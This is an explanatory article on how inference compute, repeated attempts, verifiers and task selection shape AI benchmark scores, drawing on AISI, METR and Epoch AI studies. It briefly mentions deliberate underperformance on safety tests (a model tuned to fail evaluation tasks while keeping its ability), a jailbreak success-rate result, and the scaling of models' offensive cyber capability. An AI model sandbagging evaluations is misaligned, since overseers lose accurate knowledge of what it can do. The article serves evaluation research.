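# How to read AI capability claims that rest on unreported inference compute or narrow problem classes

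## What does a score leave out?

Claims about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mostly rest on scores. A developer or an outside tester runs the system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and publishes the share it got right. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the rulers of AI "in both senses of the word" because researchers measure with them and research programmes rise or fall by them. A poor result on a speech-to-text benchmark in 1987 helped dry up funding for a generation, and a strong one on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the current wave of neural networks.

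A score depends on the model, how much computation the testers let the system use on each task, and which tasks they picked. Headlines often leave out the last two. Without them, a reader may learn little from even an accurate score about how the same system would do with more or less computation, or on different tasks.

### The terms

Developers use computation ("compute") both to train a model and to run it. Training compute goes into making the model, while inference compute, also called test-time compute, is what the finished model uses as it works on a task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer pays for training once and spreads that cost over every later use, but pays for inference on every new task. A developer can therefore raise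 inference compute only so far before the system costs too much to be useful, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out.

Models read and write text in tokens. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI bills for these reasoning tokens as output but does not show them in the answer, so a one-line reply may have taken a book's worth of text to produce. A budget is the most tokens, money or time that a system may use on one task. Testers produce a scaling curve by running the same model at many budgets and plotting its scores.

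A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. Software around it, called a scaffold, lets it run programs, search the web, keep notes, try again after a failure or work alongside copies of itself. The research group Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, changing only the scaffold makes a difference in score of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

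A test also needs a verifier, which decides whether an answer is right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used unit tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should) for software tasks, code checks against reference solutions for mathematics, and a second language model to judge answers to medical and general expert questions. A verifier can also give the model feedback while it works. Two arms of the study used the same questions but were different tests because of this feedback. In one, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct and could keep submitting until it got one right.

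The last term is elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that testers should actively make this effort. Once a model is in wide use, its users will try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in a safety test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

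Bengio and colleagues include much of this in their definition of capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Scores tend to leave out those conditions.

### One model, two true scores

Suppose a company tests one model on 100 programming tasks. Sixty are short, meaning a skilled person would need less than an hour for each, and forty are longer. The numbers here are invented.

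| What the testers allow | Short tasks solved (of 60) | Long tasks solved (of 40) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens, one attempt | 26 | 4 | 30% |
| 2 million tokens, one attempt | 33 | 12 | 45% |
| 2 million tokens per attempt, five attempts, any success counts | 42 | 16 | 58% |
| The same, short tasks only | 42 | not counted | 70% |

The company could truthfully report either 30% or 70% for the same model. But at $10 per million tokens, the test in the top row costs at most $1 per task, while the one in the bottom row costs up to $100. A small firm that reads "70%" and then pays for one cheap attempt at each task should expect a success rate closer to 30%. A security official who reads "30%" would underestimate the risk, because an attacker with $100 to spend on each task would complete well over half of them.

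The score for five attempts is called pass@5, the chance that at least one of the five is correct. The testers used unit tests to find which attempt had worked. A customer without such tests has five programs and no sure way to tell which one works. If the model had to choose one of the five itself, the score would probably fall between 45% and 58%, depending on how well it identifies the correct ones.

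How much this matters in practice depends on the shape of the scaling curve. In a survey of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) observes that testers typically report a score at one fixed level of inference compute. That score is enough for most purposes if the curve flattens early, but not if it is still climbing at high levels of compute.

### The missing facts

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a useful example. The competition gives school students six hard problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. That July, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The mathematician Terence Tao responded that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) depending on the resources and assistance a tool gets and how people report the results, though it is tempting to treat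 it as a single quantity. A reader needs answers to six questions to interpret a score like this one.

1. Which model did the testers run, in what scaffold, and is it the one on sale? OpenAI's Alexander Wei, in the announcement that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, called the company's entrant an "experimental reasoning LLM", that is, a large language model still in development. The products of the day were much weaker. The mathematician Emily Riehl, writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, noted that five commercial models in a parallel contest failed to produce one completely correct solution between them.

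2. What was the budget for each task? OpenAI kept to the students' hours and allowed no tools or internet. But a time limit does not cap computation, since a company can run many copies of a model at once. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate the methods, "including the amount of compute used".

3. How many attempts did the system make, and how did it or its testers pick the answer? Riehl explains that models often use a "best-of-n" strategy: they write several solutions, grade them, and hand in the strongest. She compares this to several students who work separately, then meet and submit only their best joint answer. Human scores would probably rise under that rule as well.

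4. Who checked the answers? For OpenAI's proofs it was three former Olympiad medallists. That is a serious check, though a different thing from marking by the competition's own jury. Where the marker is another language model, the choice of marker can itself shift the score, as Epoch AI warns.

5. How did the testers choose the tasks? A result strictly applies only to its problem class, the set from which the tested tasks came. Epoch AI looked at the 2025 problems through difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Five of them were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, an unusually mild set, and the sixth was "brutal", a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. A score of five out of six therefore placed the models somewhere in a very wide gap. A typical year, with two hard problems of the ordinary kind, would have narrowed it.

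6. How many tasks did the system try? Ten solved problems are impressive if it attempted twelve and much less so if it attempted a thousand. Small omissions count too. OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble, according to Epoch AI. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from about 67% to about 71% on the full set, which is harmless unless two rival models are a point apart.

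Readers seldom get all six answers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and looked for the settings needed to rerun the tests. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, and 95.6% lacked the token limit. For tests of agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, no record included the limits on the run. Independent confirmation was also rare, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

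These percentages probably overstate the secrecy somewhat. Reuel and colleagues collected many results through automatic converters and from leaderboards, which could easily have missed a setting that a developer mentioned deep in a technical report. But the token limit they looked for is a modest requirement. It caps the length of one reply, so a reader who knew it would still not know how much compute a long run with many replies had used. On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, against an average of 16.6% in the outsiders' records.

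Some missing details do no harm. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, and testers run it with many different prompts and settings. When Epoch AI varied these for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores agreed closely with its reruns. Missing details matter most on long, open-ended tasks, which are behind most of the striking headlines, because a system can use far more compute on them and approach the work in different ways.

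### Existence, cost and breadth

A headline of the form "AI solves X" runs together three questions, and they call for different evidence.

One success is enough to show that an AI system can do a task at all, provided that the check is sound and nobody supplied the answer. The cost and the number of failed attempts don't change this, since a correct proof is still correct if it took a million dollars of computing.

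Readers need to know the budget, the number of attempts, and any human help to judge what it took to achieve a score. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of the scaling curve are informative, because scores at high budgets indicate what well-funded users could achieve and scores at low budgets indicate what everyone else could, including people with few resources and bad intentions.

A score leaves out how wide a range of tasks it covers, which depends on how the testers chose their sample and what they excluded. At its largest budget, the hypothetical model above solves 70% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones. Anyone who saw only the first figure and applied it to programming in general would overestimate the model's success rate on long tasks, which are half of what programmers do, by 30 percentage points.

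An omission can inflate a claim, as when readers mistake a high-compute run for everyday performance or an easy set of tasks for a whole field. It can also hide ability. McFadyen and colleagues liken a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, where a failure may only mean that the time ran out. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an example from computer security. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. The leading models' horizon was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Treating the first figure as a limit would have understated the models' horizon on this kind of task about sevenfold. Larger budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that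 every model levelled off within the usual budget, so a capped score there loses very little.

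## How does extra compute at answer time raise a score?

A language model produces one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each, so making a given model compute more on a task means having it process more tokens. Users can do this serially, by extending one attempt so that later text builds on earlier text. The model can then work through more steps, run its code and read the error message, or revise a draft. Users can also run separate attempts in parallel, each starting from scratch, and pick one of the results. The serial approach takes more time, while the parallel approach mostly takes more chips. Tree search and teams of agents combine the two.

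### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300.

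Testers don't know p and have to estimate it. The obvious method is to run n attempts, count the c correct ones, and put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, showed that this estimate is biased. They instead worked out what share of all possible sets of k attempts, taken from the n, contains at least one correct attempt:

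pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If p is 1% and testers run 200 attempts, the obvious method puts pass@100 at about 55% on average, while the better estimator averages the correct 63%. The obvious method comes out low because one correct answer too few lowers the estimate by more than one too many raises it. The better estimator still needs plenty of attempts, because with n equal to k it can only give 0 or 1 for each task, which is very noisy.

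Chen and colleagues had Codex make 200 attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in their HumanEval benchmark. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

### Why the average climbs slowly

For a single task, pass@k rises steeply once k nears 1/p, but scores on whole benchmarks rise far more gradually. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from small and mid-sized open models, on sets of school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, kept rising as the number of answers grew over four orders of magnitude, often in nearly a straight line when that number was plotted on a logarithmic scale. They also tested the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real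 software bugs. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt per bug to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

A small example shows why the line is straight. Chen and colleagues give three sample problems that Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving on each attempt. The table also includes an invented fourth problem, with a chance of one in 10,000.

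| Attempts | p = 90% | p = 17% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 84% | 5% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 39% | 1% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 10% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each task's score rises steeply, but at a different amount of compute. The average rises by 13 to 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and that column doesn't show the steep curves for individual tasks.

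Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on real data, including the results of Brown and colleagues. The chance of failure on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law, with −log(average success rate) shrinking like k^(−b). They proved that this power law appears only if the density of very hard tasks, those with p near 0, behaves like p^(b−1). A smaller b means more tasks that are almost never solved and a slower rise in the average. Llama 3 8B Instruct didn't follow a power law in tests of jailbreaking (getting a model to produce forbidden output). Every prompt worked on it within the allowed number of tries, so there were no very hard cases to slow the rise, and the attackers' success rate rose faster than any power law.

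So the slope of a scaling curve depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model, and a curve from one benchmark may not carry over to another. A curve can also be flat, because sampling doesn't help when p is zero or close to it. The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues set them, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

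### Finding an answer and picking it out

High coverage helps little if you can't tell which of the generated answers is right. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the final success rate as the chance that at least one generated answer is right, multiplied by the chance of submitting a right answer when there is one.

The second factor can cancel most of the gain from the first. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answers without the answer key, using majority vote and a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers. With the best of these methods, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting helps as long as the right answer is the most common, and a few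 dozen answers are usually enough to identify the most common one. A right answer that turns up once in 1,000 attempts will lose the vote. Codex had shown the same gap earlier. An improved version scored 77.5% on HumanEval when unit tests picked from 100 programs, but 44.5% when the testers picked the program that the model gave the highest average probability.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Yang and colleagues tested five low-cost reasoning models on 100 programming problems each, for 500 cases. When each model wrote two programs and the few public examples in the problem decided between them, the models gained 31 correct results over single attempts and lost none. When each model wrote three programs and judged them itself, under a larger budget, the models gained 18 and lost 61, so the extra compute lowered the score. Yang and colleagues also compared the two ways of choosing on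 the same sets of three programs. Choosing by the public examples gave a correct program in 453 cases, and choosing by the judge did so in 376. Much of that shortfall arose because the judge returned no usable choice, not because it chose badly. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 of the 77 lost results without extra compute. On mathematics, where there were no examples to run, judging with this repair got 186 of 292 correct, almost the same as majority voting, which got 182.

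### When the checker makes mistakes

An automatic checker seems to solve the selection problem, but only if it rejects nearly all wrong answers. Take a task with p = 1% and a checker that accepts every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The checker accepts the 100 and also 99 of the others, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. A million attempts would give 10,000 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones, which is the same proportion. In general, if f is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

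p / (p + f(1 − p))

and k does not appear in it. A system that submits the first accepted answer, and gives up after 100 attempts, will be right about 44% of the time on this task instead of 63%. With unlimited attempts it still can't get past 50%. On a harder task with p = 0.1%, the same checker would leave only 9% of accepted answers right. A checker's error rate therefore has to be well below the model's success rate, and the hardest tasks, the ones for which people want many attempts, demand the best checkers.

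Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this matters in practice. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each of a range of models. They accepted the programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, about eight per problem, then used the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+ to find out which of those really worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's first try was more reliable than their accepted programs.

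They also penalized mistakes. When a correct program earned one point and an accepted but faulty one lost four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested, even if computing was free. Further attempts mostly affect the hard problems that are still unsolved, where an accepted program is more likely to be faulty. If the penalty is large enough, as it might be for security-sensitive software, the best number of attempts is zero.

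The ceiling applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, because it follows from the arithmetic, but the exact numbers won't carry over. Those results come from 2024 models on simple problems, and a minority of problems with poor tests produced most of the effect. The ceiling also affects how to read the 56% on SWE-bench Lite, where the same tests both picked the winning attempt and marked it, so a faulty fix that passed counted as a success. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, and that leaving these problems out changed little. But that check would not reveal a faulty fix that passes every time.

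### Search and revision

Tree search scores the steps of an answer as the model writes them, whereas repeated sampling scores only complete answers. In beam search, a model writes several possible first steps and a second model scores them. The system keeps the best few, writes several continuations of each, and repeats the process. Lookahead search writes a few steps beyond each candidate step before scoring it. If the scores are accurate, the system uses less compute on reasoning that doesn't lead to a correct answer.

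*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 500 competition mathematics questions, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and up to 256 answers per question. Beam search did clearly better than sampling whole answers at small budgets, but often did worse at large ones. Lookahead search generally came last, partly because the lookahead itself uses up budget. The imperfect checker is probably the other reason. A thorough search finds whatever the checker scores highly, which here included answers padded with repetitive steps or cut down to one or two steps. Beam search's decline at larger budgets appeared on easy questions. It stayed ahead on harder ones, but no method made much progress on the hardest.

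Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its own answers. Revision improved the average answer, but it turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so they kept every draft and chose among them at the end. Spending all the compute on revising one line of work was best for easy questions, while a mixture of fresh starts and revisions was best for harder ones, presumably because the first approach was more often wrong. By choosing the best method for each difficulty level, they matched ordinary sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question.

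Yang and colleagues give a simple condition for when revision pays. Let p now be the share of first drafts that are right, r the share of wrong drafts that revision fixes, and d the share of right drafts that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pd

which is positive only when p is below r/(r + d). If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it helps a model that starts below 80% and harms one that starts above. The better a model already is at a kind of task, the less it should be second-guessing itself.

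### Cases where more reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning within a single attempt can also make models less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks that show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, models had to say how many fruits there are, given an apple, an orange and some irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. As reasoning grew longer, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this.

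In the study's most dramatic result, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit questions with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers. R1 chose how long to reason, and Gema and colleagues ranked its five answers to each question by length. Some answers may have run longer because the reasoning had already gone wrong, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 did not show the drop, though Opus 4 still did. They also designed the tasks to provoke the problem, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but these results give no reason to expect that on most tasks.

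In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach a right answer and then abandon it. They cut off the reasoning after every step and made the model answer on the spot. Across several models that reason about images, stopping at the first correct point would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average. Nobody could use that rule in practice, because knowing when to stop requires the answer key. The higher accuracy is another coverage figure, since it counts a question as solved if any of the forced answers is right. Some of those right answers will be lucky guesses, but luck can't explain all of them, because models abandoned right answers about twice as often on open-ended questions, where guessing is harder, as on multiple-choice ones. Simply stopping earlier saved tokens but didn't prevent models from abandoning right answers.

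The safe length of reasoning seems to depend on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the threshold for excessive reasoning at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. A fixed token budget for a whole benchmark will be too large for some tasks and too small for others.

### Dividing a budget

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) used more than 30 billion tokens generated by eight open models, and found that the best method depends on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget.

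McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, at the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the long run solved 42%, while at least one of the ten short runs solved 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the split made little difference (63% against 65%, on only twelve problems), and three of the newest models did better with one long run. Newer models generally gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks tested. Short runs don't help on a task that needs a long one, and newer models seem to make better use of long runs. The 61% is coverage, and expert questions rarely come with a checker, so a user who had to choose among ten different answers would score lower.

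Agents can also share what they find. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave 100 copies of the open model Qwen3.8-27B twelve hours on each of 12 tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. The copies worked either alone or in teams of ten with a shared message board, and only the best result counted. On 10 of the 12 tasks, the best result from the ten teams beat the best from 100 copies working alone. On four tasks they also tried a single team of 100, and the ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%.

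Extra compute can pay for more attempts, of which only the best is kept. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts averages about μ + σ√(2 ln N) when N is large. The second term grows very slowly, so once there are many attempts, raising the average score helps more than adding attempts. On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52 points with a standard deviation of 12, and teams averaged 79 with a standard deviation of 8.5. Exact values for the bell curve put the best of 100 agents at about 82 and the best of ten teams at about 92. A single huge team makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from the second term. On the same task, doubling a lone agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average by less than a point.

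This is good evidence that organisation matters as well as the amount of compute, but the sizes of the gains are less certain. Wang and colleagues ran only ten teams per task, so each "best of ten teams" is the top score from a single batch. The formula also predicted the wrong direction for the difference on three of the 12 tasks. The phrase "100 agents" in a headline doesn't fully describe a budget, because the same 100 agents can score quite differently depending on how they work together.

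### Why code, formal proof and security gain most

All of these methods work best when an external checker can easily separate right answers from wrong ones. Formal proof comes closest to this ideal. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as never accepting a wrong proof, so every gain in coverage becomes a gain in score. If the checker rejects a good proof, the system can try again. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the largest gain came on a task of this kind, where the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55.

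Checking code is less reliable, because tests cover only some of what a program might do, but they run in seconds and their error messages help the model with its next try. In security, an attacker can usually tell from the target whether an attack has worked. Many security tests copy this by hiding a secret string that a model can obtain only by breaking in, which leaves little room for a false success. An attacker also needs only one break-in, so pass@k is close to the right measure of this risk, even though it overstates a model's everyday reliability.

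The attacker must also be able to fail many times without consequences. A test environment allows that, but a live system may lock an account after a few wrong guesses. Yang and colleagues show how important it is to be able to start again. In their tasks with everyday apps, each action changes the state of the accounts, so a system can't make four attempts and keep the best. It can only compare plans before acting or review its progress along the way. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five low-cost models on these tasks, comparing plans raised the success rate from 49% to 51%, while regular self-review lowered it to 34%.

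## How far do scores rise with the budget, and where do they level off?

The broadest test of this so far is the AISI-led study by McFadyen and colleagues. They ran three successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 line (5, 5.2 and 5.4) in the same scaffold on five benchmarks. All six models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The study also used AISI's earlier results from two security tests, one covering ten models and the other five. The newest model in those tests was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

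Each attempt had a budget of 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 million on FrontierMath, HealthBench and TerminalBench (command-line tasks), and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects). For security, a model had 50 million tokens for each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks (break-ins to find a hidden string) and 100 million for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so a budget of 10 million tokens allows much less than 10 million tokens of new text.

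The scaffold made such long attempts possible by replacing the older part of the record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. On the five main benchmarks, the models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if the last three or more submissions meant the same thing. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without. On the security tests, all attempts included feedback.

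### Reading the curve

For each attempt i, let s_i be the best score it ever earned and κ_i the number of tokens it had used when it first earned that score. The attempt's own curve is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the published curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, its height at 1 million tokens is the share of attempts that had submitted a correct answer by then. It can never fall, even if a model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

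To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the height of the curve, and g is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60% to 63% over the last doubling, g is about 10. A curve counted as flat when g was below 1, or a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. That is a strict test for a small sample. In each feedback arm, a model made 60 attempts on the 12 FrontierMath problems, so a single success in the last doubling gives a g of 5.5.

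The low end of these curves may understate what models can do with small budgets, and the curves would then overstate the gain from larger ones. A point at 1 million tokens comes from the first part of a run that was allowed 10 million. METR notes that this matches a separate run with a 1-million-token limit only if the model would work the same way under both limits. A model that knew its budget was small might submit sooner, just as a person with a day to finish a job plans differently from a person with a week. METR says that nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

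### Gains beyond the usual budget

For each benchmark, the table gives the average gain in score when the budget rises from the largest that testers usually allow to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
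| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little because its two budgets were close together. Its scores were still rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. TerminalBench tasks usually have a time limit, which the researchers converted into tokens. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows only 15 minutes. When AISI measured from 1 million to 10 million tokens instead, it found a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The same experiment can therefore be reported as a gain of about a point or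 about a quarter on software tasks, depending on the starting budget.

The margins of error on the two largest gains are nearly as wide as the gains, probably because the models differed so much. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. That test had only 12 problems, so the average gain was about one and a half problems. McFadyen and colleagues add that the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

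The evidence is stronger in computer security. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. About 8% of the tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved at 50 million. When each doubling adds the same number of points, each further point takes more tokens than the one before. If a doubling adds five points, gaining ten points takes four times the starting budget, and gaining twenty takes sixteen times.

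A single attempt was still cheap, averaging about $10 at the 50-million-token limit and never reaching $60. Testers pay far more in total because they run many tasks and attempt each one several times. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at very small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

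More spending does not help with all security work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, where an agent investigates an attack from recorded data, more spending brought no meaningful improvement, and the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved its score at lower cost. Success there depended on finding the right evidence. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task, instead of two, to break encryption schemes. With the extra time, the model solved 47 of the 49 tasks in the first tier, up from 42. It also broke nine more full-strength schemes in the second tier, but mostly through faults in the software rather than weaknesses in the encryption itself. The extra time helped the model build and run its attacks, but did not give it new skill in cryptanalysis.

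### Why a curve goes flat

A flat curve may mean that the model can't do the remaining tasks, that few tasks remain, or that something in the test stopped it. McFadyen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on The Last Ones because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

The stopping rule also matters. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Those attempts had tokens left, so a larger budget alone would have changed nothing, though a scaffold that pushed the model to try a new approach might have. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts used the whole budget, so a higher cap could help there.

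HealthBench has the flattest curve of all, but only when the budget goes to longer attempts. At the same total budget, one long run succeeded 50% of the time and the best of ten short ones 78%. Some of that gap may come from the marking. The language model that marked the answers differed from two stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24, where a perfect answer scores 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because marks were too high about as often as too low. The errors do cancel in an average, but not in the best of several marks, because picking the highest mark favors answers that were marked too high. If ten answers were equally good and the errors were independent, the best mark would be about 0.37 too high on average. Errors on the same question tend to go together, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but some of the 28-point gain is likely to be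 noise.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended problems, which have no fixed right answer, as the agents used more tokens. The agents improved quickly at first, then more and more slowly, until one long run did worse than independent attempts using the same total number of tokens. Human contestants on past problems kept improving at an increasing rate. METR also expects agents' gains to slow sooner than people's on most current tasks. Whether an agent or a person does better can therefore depend on how much time the tester gives each.

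### How much of the gain would a user get?

Part of the measured gain depends on feedback about whether each answer is correct, which many users don't have. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Trying again after the first answer added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. For an expert question, this feedback amounts to an answer key, but programmers can get it from their tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, trying again added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no clear difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

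The scoring is generous even without feedback, since an attempt gets credit if any of its submissions is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer kept it. The comparisons between long and parallel attempts held under all three scoring rules. A small pilot suggested that on some benchmarks a model could recover much of the lost score by choosing among its own submissions, a slightly more hopeful result than earlier studies of selection found.

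Someone who asks a hard factual question and can't check the answer should therefore expect less than the 8-point gain. Software and security users can check their results, so they should see gains closer to the published curves. They might do better, since the study used one simple scaffold for every benchmark without tuning it to each.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can beat an older one at the same budget by solving tasks that the older one couldn't, by solving the same tasks more often, or by solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful attempt takes, both measured only on tasks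 within the model's reach.

The table shows their regression estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
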